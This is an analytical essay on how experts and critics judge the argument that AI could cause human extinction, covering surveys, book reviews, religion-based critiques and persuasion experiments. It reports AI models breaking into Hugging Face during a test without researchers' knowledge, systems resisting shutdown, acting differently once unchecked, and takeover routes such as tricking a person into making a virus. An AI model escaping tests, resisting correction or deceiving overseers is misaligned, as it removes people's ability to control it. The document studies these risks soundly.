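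In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of the newer question. One was general, one added a limit of a hundred years, and one asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. The median answer was 10 per cent for the version about control and 5 per cent for the other two. The control version should not have had the higher median, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and cannot be more likely than all of them together. Psychologists have often found this error. People judge an event more probable when a cause is included, even though the cause makes the claim more specific.

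*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the survey published in September 2026, the share was 51 per cent across the three versions of the question, according to Portfolio, and 26 per cent of respondents gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

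The rise in the median from 5 to 10 per cent may greatly overstate the growth in concern, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Only 51 per cent of respondents answered 10 or above, and if 2 per cent of them had said 5 instead, the median would probably have stayed at 5. On the general question, the average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. The spread of answers is more informative than the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of respondents said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

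Dietterich, a former president of AAAI and a member of the 2009 panel, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the way the AI Impacts survey asks about extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. AI Impacts had invited him to take part, but he declined after reading the questions. If many sceptics do the same, the results will exaggerate how concerned researchers are.

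The response rates are low enough to make this possible. In the newest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a rate of about 10 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in 2023. It analysed 1,580 of the new answers after removing people it had invited by mistake. In *FAQ*, Grace defends the method, mostly with figures from 2023. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. Respondents received money for taking part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few can have left in disgust. Grace admits that she knows of a few people who stayed away because of their opinions, and that safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part.

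Grace's best evidence concerns people who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 per cent, so committed worriers did not produce the result. This is convincing, but if people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same median as everyone else, the median is not the product of much thought. Grace says that the answers are rough estimates and probably not reliable forecasts.

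Self-selection can matter a great deal when organisers don't guard against it. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the question before the speakers began, and their average answer was 50.5 per cent.

In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Cian O'Donovan and his team at University College London describe asking more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Portfolio reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a public debate full of extreme promises and threats reflects researchers' opinions. The result shows that extinction is seldom a researcher's main worry, but not that researchers think it improbable, since someone could give it a 10 per cent chance and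 still worry more about fake videos. Grace objects that only 4 per cent of those invited took part.

AI Impacts found a similar pattern. In its newest survey, 83 per cent of respondents thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

Whatever their bias, the surveys refute the claim that people who work on AI do not take the danger seriously. About 760 of the researchers in the latest survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extinction-level outcome. Grace regards refuting that claim as a main purpose of the work. How well those 760 represent the other invited researchers remains uncertain, and the survey probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, whose staff publish less than they used to.

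### A second book, with a different demand

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Their argument resembles Bostrom's, but it concerns the systems that companies now train, whereas Bostrom wrote about unspecified future machines and thought good preparation might avert disaster. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises their case. They argue that engineers grow these systems rather than design them, so nobody can inspect the systems' plans. They also argue that the goals instilled by training will not be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself, and that intelligence has no ceiling at the human level. They concluded that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will kill everyone,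 and they wanted governments to prevent this through an international agreement.

Several of the critics who took *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* most seriously were already worried about AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, wrote that he disagreed most with the book about how many chances people would have to get safety right. He expected many before a failure could end the world, though he thought people could easily waste them all. Yudkowsky's older argument depended on an AI that improves itself so quickly that its makers get only one attempt. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, thought the book still assumed a single attempt but didn't properly defend the claim that AI would improve so quickly.

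The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the comparison between training and evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured people who had children, yet it produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to miss its target in the same way. MacAskill replied that developers can do things evolution could not, such as testing a system in thousands of situations, looking inside it and adjusting the training. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think this is enough, because a system may behave well while it is weak and differently once nobody can stop it. The central disagreement is whether tests on today's systems reveal anything about much stronger ones. Critics of *Superintelligence* could hardly have argued about that in 2014, when there were no comparable systems to test.

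Reviewers further from the field reacted more as Sandberg and Yudkowsky would have predicted. Steven Levy, a longtime technology journalist, wrote in *Wired* that his gut feeling was that the scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but that he could not be sure the authors were wrong. Scott Alexander was much more sympathetic, but he had doubts about the book's fictional account of a takeover, which relied on a sudden leap in ability, and he was less certain of doom than the authors.

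The timing objection Ng raised has largely disappeared. In 2014, people who warned about AI had to explain why anyone should care about a machine that might be decades away. By September 2026, some of them thought it was close. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A milder form of the objection survives among forecasters. Portfolio notes that the median expert on one panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. But they disagree over years or decades, whereas Brooks had spoken of centuries.

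The complaint that the warnings come from outsiders has also disappeared. Selman remembered it as the common view in 2009. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. He works at Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced systems.

Critics still say that nobody has explained how the killing would happen. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Soares had suggested that an AI might create new organisms in an automated laboratory. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thought it might trick a person into making a virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer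 science, compared this to building with Lego without instructions. He said that temperature, order and environment all have to be right and that one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse, since otherwise drug design would be very easy.

Xing, who knows how laboratories work, gives a more detailed version of Davis's doubt that intelligence brings power. The objection is strong if an AI system is only slightly better than a good biologist but weaker if it is far better, and the two sides disagree partly about whether such a system is possible. Soares could also answer that ruling out one weapon does not rule out the rest. But that answer strengthens Khlaaf's complaint, because critics can never test a claim if its supporters propose another route whenever one fails. The claims about aims and resistance to correction are easier to test, since researchers can observe whether existing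 systems evade instructions.

Reviewers of the second book also had to consider its call for something close to a ban on AI research, which hardly anyone demanded in 2015. Alexander reported then that sceptics and believers both rejected such bans, and that this was much of what they had in common. A researcher who accepted most of Yudkowsky and Soares's premises could therefore still reject the book for its remedy. When AI Impacts asked in December 2024 which pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent wanted it faster, 29 per cent wanted no change and 34 per cent wanted it slower. Only 9 per cent chose "much slower", up from 5 per cent a year earlier. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing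 or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The wording differs too much for a direct comparison, but slowing down is evidently now a respectable opinion.

Experts still disagree about the danger itself. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a questionnaire that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet sent to researchers and experts in the Nordic countries. Of the 50 who took part, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the evidence very weak, and some thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

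*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was received more favorably a year after it appeared. According to a Bloomberg article reported by the Greek site Insider.gr, the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years. Then, in late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other companies soon reported similar incidents. People who became more worried may have been responding partly to a vivid example, but they also had a good reason to revise their opinions, because systems that break out of a test are evidence that AI may pursue aims its makers did not intend. The break-in is much weaker evidence that such a system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it, the premise Davis and Xing had doubted.

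## Explaining the worry as ideology or religion

While Yudkowsky and Sandberg tried to explain why people dismiss the catastrophe argument, other writers have tried to explain why technologists believe it, often by comparing them to members of a religion. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave the best-known explanation of this kind at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016, in a talk published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He noticed that many believers were extremely clever and could out-argue almost anyone, and he wondered whether something about very clever minds made them easy to convert.

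A science-fiction writer recommended the talk on Boing Boing (2016) that December and called the idea it attacked "fundamentally evidence-free". Almost ten years later, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) introduced the talk to readers again.

Cegłowski distinguished two ways of judging a strange claim and applied both to AI risk. Suppose people in funny robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone who takes the inside view asks how they know and weighs their answers. Someone who takes the outside view notices that the visitors wear robes, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they are a cult, even without finding a flaw in their reasoning.

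He was also open about using ridicule. He described a robot comedian that spends a weekend making itself funnier, then on Monday tells its makers a joke and they die laughing. He admitted that this was a caricature of Bostrom's argument, meant to vaccinate his listeners against it. But ridicule makes people resistant to good arguments as well as bad ones.

### Cegłowski on the premises

Cegłowski reduced the argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to six premises. Four together imply that a superhuman machine is possible in principle: minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, human intelligence is not the upper limit, and computers can still become much smaller and faster. The other two are that a machine would think at electronic speed and that it would want to improve itself.

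His version therefore depends on an intelligence explosion, which several of his objections address. He argues that he could not make himself a great neurosurgeon by operating on the part of his brain that does neurosurgery, because brains are too interconnected, and an AI might be the same. A new mind might also need years of contact with people, as children do. He also argues that much of what looks like individual intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation. Intel's best chip designers, for example, would need centuries to make another chip if they were stranded on a desert island.

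These are good reasons to doubt that a machine could take over in a weekend, but they matter less to Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which puts little weight on sudden self-improvement. The desert island comparison also doesn't fit an AI system with an internet connection.

Cegłowski also observed that AI was advancing because researchers trained fairly simple neural networks on large amounts of data, and that the trained networks were opaque, with no obvious part for a machine to improve. He found this reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares later described AI systems in much the same way but drew the opposite conclusion, because no one can check an opaque system's plans.

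To show that intelligence need not bring ambition, he described the cleverest person he had ever met, a roommate who did nothing but smoke cannabis and play World of Warcraft. He also doubted that a complex mind would have a goal as simple as making paper clips. He may be right about both, but a company that wants its AI system to work will keep training it until it does, and the roommate had no such training. Complex motives aren't reliably safe either, as human history shows.

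His most memorable examples are about whether intelligence brings power. Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats, and an AI on a server would have no body. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill emus that were troubling farmers, but the emus scattered and the soldiers failed. Yet most people do get their cats to the vet, and hunters and settlers had wiped out the emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island in the early nineteenth century. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so without bodies. The examples do show that intelligence doesn't guarantee victory, which is a reason to put the fourth premise well below certainty.

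One of Cegłowski's objections supports the argument he was attacking. He argued that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they will never program stable morals into a machine that rewrites itself, especially if they get only one chance. This is a reason to give up on that particular remedy but not to dismiss the danger, since the difficulty of getting a machine's aims right is part of the original argument.

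*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the objections to the premises before turning to how people conduct such debates. Another defender of the argument returned to the story that opened Cegłowski's talk, in which physicists in 1945 asked whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and calculated that it would not. This defender pointed out that the physicists did the calculation instead of just mocking the idea. Cegłowski's point was that they could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions, whereas the study of the mind is about as advanced as alchemy was in the seventeenth century. If he is right, nobody can calculate whether a runaway AI is likely or how large the margin of safety is.

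### Cegłowski on the believers

In the second half of the talk, Cegłowski asked how the belief changes the people who hold it. He argued that those who think trillions of future lives depend on AI will find malaria and poverty unimportant, and that some will decide they should take over the world before a machine does. Bostrom had listed six skills that an AI would need in order to take over, among them hacking, strategy and social manipulation. Cegłowski thought that believers in Silicon Valley were practising these skills, which he called "AI cosplay". His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator.

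These complaints may well be fair, but a true belief can also make people insufferable. His evidence consists of anecdotes about one industry, and he did not compare the believers with equally ambitious people who had never worried about AI.

He called the belief "Religion 2.0". In his account, the imagined machine is all-powerful and all-knowing, believers must act immediately, and somebody is always asking for money. He counted four ways the machine might offer immortality, including scans of frozen heads. He also claimed that anyone who accepts AI risk has to accept nanotechnology, uploaded minds and the colonisation of the galaxy. That is a fair description of what many Extropians believed, but a person can accept every premise of the catastrophe argument without believing any of it or expecting to live forever.

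He also said that alarmists rely on multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. Bostrom did write about astronomical numbers of future minds. But the median estimate in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10 per cent, which is not tiny, and a risk that large matters even if we count only the eight billion people now alive.

Two of his complaints do bear on whether the belief is true. He thought enthusiasts gain credibility with one another by having outlandish ideas, and he called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment. Bad arguments will survive for a long time in a community that rewards strange conclusions and can't test them. The complaint about experiments is weaker now that researchers can observe whether AI systems evade instructions, but they still can't test an actual takeover.

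### Comparisons with religion

Dale Carrico, a lecturer in rhetoric at Berkeley, had been making a similar criticism of transhumanists for years. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (Carrico, 2007), he argued that transhumanists had turned the traditional attributes of God into engineering goals. In the wording of the later *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013), omniscience becomes superintelligence, omnipotence becomes "supercapacitation", and perfect goodness becomes superabundance. He thought each goal seemed plausible because it drew on a real problem. Talk of Friendly AI, for example, in his view exaggerated ordinary questions about network security and usable software.

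His evidence is a close reading of futurist writing and a list of broken promises, such as nuclear power too cheap to meter and the paperless office. In Amor Mundi's *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), he predicted that enthusiasts would eventually tire of waiting for moon bases and immortality pills. He also argued that if researchers had the wrong idea of intelligence, faster chips would no more produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of abacuses would. This was a good objection to people who treated Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, as a timetable for AI. It has become less persuasive as researchers have used bigger computers to train much more capable systems.

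Carrico said that commitments to democracy and equality drove his critique, and that it was not ultimately about technology. Some of the people he criticized could accept that. Cannon (2008), a transhumanist, wrote in *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude* that Carrico knew the movement better than any other opponent he had come across. He also found much to agree with.

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, made a more systematic comparison. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) matched popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. His later book of the same name also drew on interviews with roboticists and AI researchers. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) describes four elements that Geraci found in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and of Ray Kurzweil.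 The last column of the table applies these elements to the catastrophe argument.

| Element | Moravec and Kurzweil | The catastrophe argument |
|---|---|---|
| A world split in two | Mind against body, software against hardware | Not needed |
| Alienation | Brains learn slowly and bodies die | Not needed |
| A glorious new world | Thinking machines spread through the universe | No paradise |
| Transformed human beings | People upload their minds and live on | People die or lose control |

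The hopeful view of AI resembles religion much more closely than the frightening one does. Religious prophecies of the end usually promise that the faithful will be saved, while the catastrophe argument offers believers nothing. A wish for immortality might explain why someone agrees with Kurzweil, but it is an odd explanation for agreeing with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two views share some history, since Yudkowsky hoped for superintelligent AI before he came to fear it. Beth Singler, another contributor to the symposium, traced both hope and despair about AI to anxiety. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) still begins from the hopeful view, in which technology frees people from death.

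Geraci thinks the parallels count against the prophecies, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But in *Engineering Prophecies* he concedes that Moravec and Kurzweil have measurements of technical progress, which visionaries lack. He then criticises how they use those measurements. Exponential growth can't continue forever, and he wrote in 2018 that a program that suggests replies to emails is a very long way from a godlike machine. These are objections to the forecast, and they don't depend on its resemblance to religion. The objection about emails also has to be updated as programs change.

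### Ideology and the race to build AGI

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism (which hopes to spread intelligence through the universe), rationalism (here the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing), effective altruism (which seeks the ways of doing the most good) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). Their paper on it appeared in April 2024.

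Gebru and Torres asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they concluded that much of the motivation comes from these ideologies and that the ideologies have their roots in Anglo-American eugenics. Their evidence is historical, tracing the movements' shared origins and listing who belonged to each. Part of this history is easy to confirm. Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky were all on the Extropians mailing list, and according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Bostrom came across the ideas behind *Superintelligence* when he became a transhumanist.

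A list of affiliations can show where an idea came from, but not why each person who holds it was convinced. Globaia, a data sheet based on the paper, notes that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. The history also doesn't explain why some researchers, according to Bart Selman, grew more worried when machine perception began to work, or why AI Impacts respondents who had hardly thought about the subject still gave risk estimates with the usual median.

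The thesis is also about people who want to build AGI, whether or not they fear it. Someone who accepted the whole thesis could still believe the catastrophe argument, and might be more worried than before, since people who expect their machine to bring utopia may be careless with it.

Two recent reviews examined the literature itself rather than its authors' affiliations. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers, each read by at least two of the three reviewers. The reviewers found bold claims with little support and a habit of describing AI as a rival to humans. A considerable share of the papers connected loss of control with consciousness or similar inner states. One author expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality.

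This is the best evidence these critics offer, because others can check it by reading the same papers. It shows that much of the academic writing is poor. But the catastrophe argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious. The review also left out books, including Bostrom's, although Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that unreviewed writing dominates the debate. They also name the investor Marc Andreessen among those who brought existential risk into American politics, which is strange because he calls the worry a moral panic.

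*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) connects speculation about AI with science fiction, religious longing and the interests of the technology industry. Grba objects that there is no reason to expect a program to invent the idea of domination and adopt it as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom would agree, since he argued that a machine would seek power as a means to some other goal. But Grba finds it plausible that engineers might irreversibly hand critical tasks to powerful systems they can't properly control. This scenario is much closer to the catastrophe argument than the one he rejects.

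### Origins and motives

In the comments on Amor Mundi's *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a reader called "Utilitarian" replied to Carrico that people take antibiotics and homeopathic remedies for the same reasons, so finding out which works requires examining the treatments themselves.

Another commenter replied that no impartial examination was coming from inside the movement because it was a cult. He recalled a member of Yudkowsky's SL4 mailing list who claimed to have almost destroyed the world the previous Christmas by trying to program an AI, and said that nobody on the list had found this outrageous. He was working from memory, but if the story is accurate, it is more useful than a comparison with the Book of Revelation because it shows people failing to notice that a claim was wildly improbable, which bears on how far to trust their judgement. "Utilitarian" agreed that the chance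 of the programmer destroying the world had been close to zero, but denied that the movement had a single guru and said that its leading figures often criticised one another.

Motives can also explain why some people dismiss the danger. Engineers with shares in AI companies have a reason to, and so does a scholar who studies surveillance or discrimination by algorithms, if existential risk is taking money and attention that she thinks her subject deserves. Cegłowski wanted his industry to worry about surveillance. Convincing his audience that superintelligence was a distraction would have helped, but that doesn't make his objections wrong.

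The number of explanations is a reason for caution. Critics have attributed the worry to religion, eugenics, megalomania and fear of death, and Ali (2019), who thought Geraci had neglected race and colonialism, added a "White Crisis". Each explanation can fit the same few famous believers. Testing one would require comparing worried and unworried researchers with equal knowledge of AI to see whether the worried ones are more often transhumanists or more afraid of dying, which none of these critics has done.

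### What a persuasive argument is worth

A better case for the outside view begins with the listener's own limitations. In his twenties, Cegłowski listened to a radio programme about conspiracies and the paranormal while driving home through the Vermont forests. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was very easy to persuade. Scott Alexander had a similar experience with eccentric books on ancient history. Each book convinced him, then its rebuttal did, and the books contradicted one another, so they could not all be right. He concluded that someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in a field should not change his mind whenever he hears a convincing one, and he called this "epistemic learned helplessness".

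An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a listener gives some danger a 1 per cent chance of being real before hearing the case for it. If it is real, there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody will produce an argument he finds compelling. The probability that the danger is real, once he has heard such an argument, then depends on how often false alarms come with equally compelling ones. The table covers 1,000 such dangers, of which 10 are real.

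| | False alarms compelling 30% of the time | False alarms compelling 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers with a compelling argument | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms with a compelling argument | 297 | about 30 |
| Chance that a danger with a compelling argument is real | about 3% | about 23% |

The listener has heard the same argument in both cases and found it equally convincing. The difference in the results comes from how easily clever people can make a false alarm sound convincing. The 90 per cent figure has little effect, since raising it to 100 would change the results only to about 3.3 and 25 per cent.

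If, as Cegłowski's remarks about the community suggest, enthusiasts reward outlandish conclusions, spend years polishing their case and can't test it, they will produce more compelling false alarms. Hearing three independent compelling arguments would raise the chance in the first column to about 21 per cent, but three people who learned the argument on the same mailing list provide little more evidence than one. Hostile experts who look for a flaw and fail to find it provide better evidence, and so do predictions that come true.

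Discounting an argument because persuasive people are often wrong makes sense for those who can't check the argument themselves. A physicist at Los Alamos in 1945 could work through the calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and so didn't need to ask how often persuasive colleagues were wrong.

A listener who applies the discount also has to apply it to Cegłowski, who is at least as entertaining as the people he criticises. Someone who has pulled over for fear of UFOs should be wary of feeling converted by his talk too. If the listener distrusts persuasive speakers on both sides, his estimate will stay fairly close to where it started, and the example doesn't show where it should start. If false alarms are compelling 30 per cent of the time, a person who starts at one in a million ends at three in a million, and a person who starts at 10 per cent ends at 25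 per cent.

Even the sceptical result in the table leaves a 3 per cent chance, and Rabi's reply to Fermi about deadly risks applies to that too. A listener who arrives at that estimate can reasonably refuse to join the movement, but he has good reason to want someone competent to check the argument.

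## Experiments that put the arguments to AI researchers and forecasters

AI researchers are an obvious group to ask whether the catastrophe argument is sound, but surveys such as those by AI Impacts collect their probability estimates without first presenting the argument. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, presented it to 97 AI researchers in separate interviews and recorded their objections. Severin Field later had AI experts read short texts about the danger, and the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, offered forecasters money for persuading one another. All three then checked whether participants had changed their minds.

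### An hour with an interviewer

Gates chose 92 of the interviewees at random from researchers who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. The other five came from recommendations, according to *Interviews*, the project's website. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates describes emailing strangers, paying those who agreed to take part, and talking to each on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes.

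Gates asked the interviewees about two claims, stated in plain words. The first, the alignment problem, is that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second, instrumental convergence, is that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them. The interviewees split fairly evenly over both.

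People who rejected the claim about designers' intentions often expected engineers to solve such problems during normal development. Others said that testers would catch faults before release, that designers would not choose an objective that caused trouble, or that alignment need not be perfect. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, so the danger could be no worse than what people already do to each other. This argument holds only if the system is about as powerful as a person. The usual replies about shutdown were that designers would choose an objective that gave the system no incentive to avoid it, and that humans or other AI systems would be supervising.

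In most of these objections, the speaker concedes that a system could go wrong but predicts that somebody will prevent it. Many researchers gave Gates a more general version of this prediction, saying that AI companies, governments or society at large had the problem under control or soon would. Some said that it was not theirs to address. Scientists normally leave problems to specialists, which is reasonable if there are enough specialists. Gates suggested telling these researchers how small and poorly funded the safety community was compared with the community building the systems.

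Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point that people would eventually build AGI, a term Gates left vague. Another 22 per cent thought it would never happen, mostly because they could not see current methods leading there. But "never" was not always a firm opinion, since nine of the 30 people who said at any point that AGI would not happen went on to estimate when it might. The same may be true of the quarter of fellows who chose "never" in Etzioni's poll, which included no follow-up question.

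Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Fifty-one per cent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said the interview had led them to do something new at work.

These figures are high for one conversation, but Gates had no control group of similar researchers who were not interviewed. Some people would have changed their minds anyway during those months. In April 2022, for example, OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions. The question about beliefs was also yes-or-no, so someone who had become less worried could have answered yes. Gates thought the interviewer's manner mattered too, and compared the conversations to therapy, in which the relationship affects how open people are to a discussion, however good the arguments are.

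Gates also often didn't ask people whether they had changed their minds if they seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have done so. Of the 58 people asked, 24 (41 per cent) said they had. If everyone else would have said no, the figure for the whole group would be 25 per cent. Of the 55 people asked about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, but Gates was less likely to ask those who had rejected the arguments. None of the people who later did something new at work had expressed that interest.

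### Tools and agents

Field turned Gates's interviews into a questionnaire. Claude, Anthropic's language model, extracted the main objections from 42 of the transcripts, and Field reworded the top nine as statements for people to agree or disagree with. The two studies therefore aren't independent evidence of which objections matter most.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 answered. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table covers six of the survey's statements. It gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each one, and each group's average rating from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

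| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
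| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the group had only seven people, and most of them came from the fellowship that funded the study. Their results therefore call for caution. They differed only slightly from everyone else on whether AI will try to preserve itself, but greatly on whether people could turn it off even if it did. This suggests that many academics and engineers accept something close to instrumental convergence but doubt that it would matter.

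Field saw two worldviews in the answers. People who regarded AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, an off switch would work, the risks were overstated and AGI should come soon. People who regarded it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected self-preservation drives and wanted precautions. But Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at a correlation of 0.25 one belief accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Many respondents must have held some beliefs from each worldview. Since 43 per cent thought the risks overstated and 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 per cent thought both.

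Field also suggested that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all.) People who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

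Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of −0.23 explains about 5 per cent of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Researchers can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half the respondents expected self-preservation drives, although nearly two-thirds had barely encountered the term for the argument behind that expectation.

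Field tested this more directly with a reading experiment. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four texts assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were a passage on alignment by Stuart Russell, part of Bill Joy's 2000 essay, and a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a control, was a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern rose slightly, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect.

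Field took this as a sign that the worldviews are robust, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference between the texts. Of the 111 respondents, 87 continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If changes in rating varied as much as the ratings themselves, the experiment would have had a good chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if it was about a full point on the five-point scale. Few people change their rating that much after reading for less than five minutes.

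### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about political and economic events a year or two ahead. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons. They could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

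Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these final medians.

| Outcome caused by AI | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
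| More than 10% of humans die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters gave low figures but did not dismiss the subject. When the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

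In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if they had looked for confirmation of their existing beliefs, because they would not face an embarrassing result for decades. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

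The overestimate suggests bias, but the extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence of it, because the catastrophe argument is about machines that did not exist in 2022. Someone who accepted the argument could consistently expect nothing unusual in 2024 and still expect a catastrophe by 2080.

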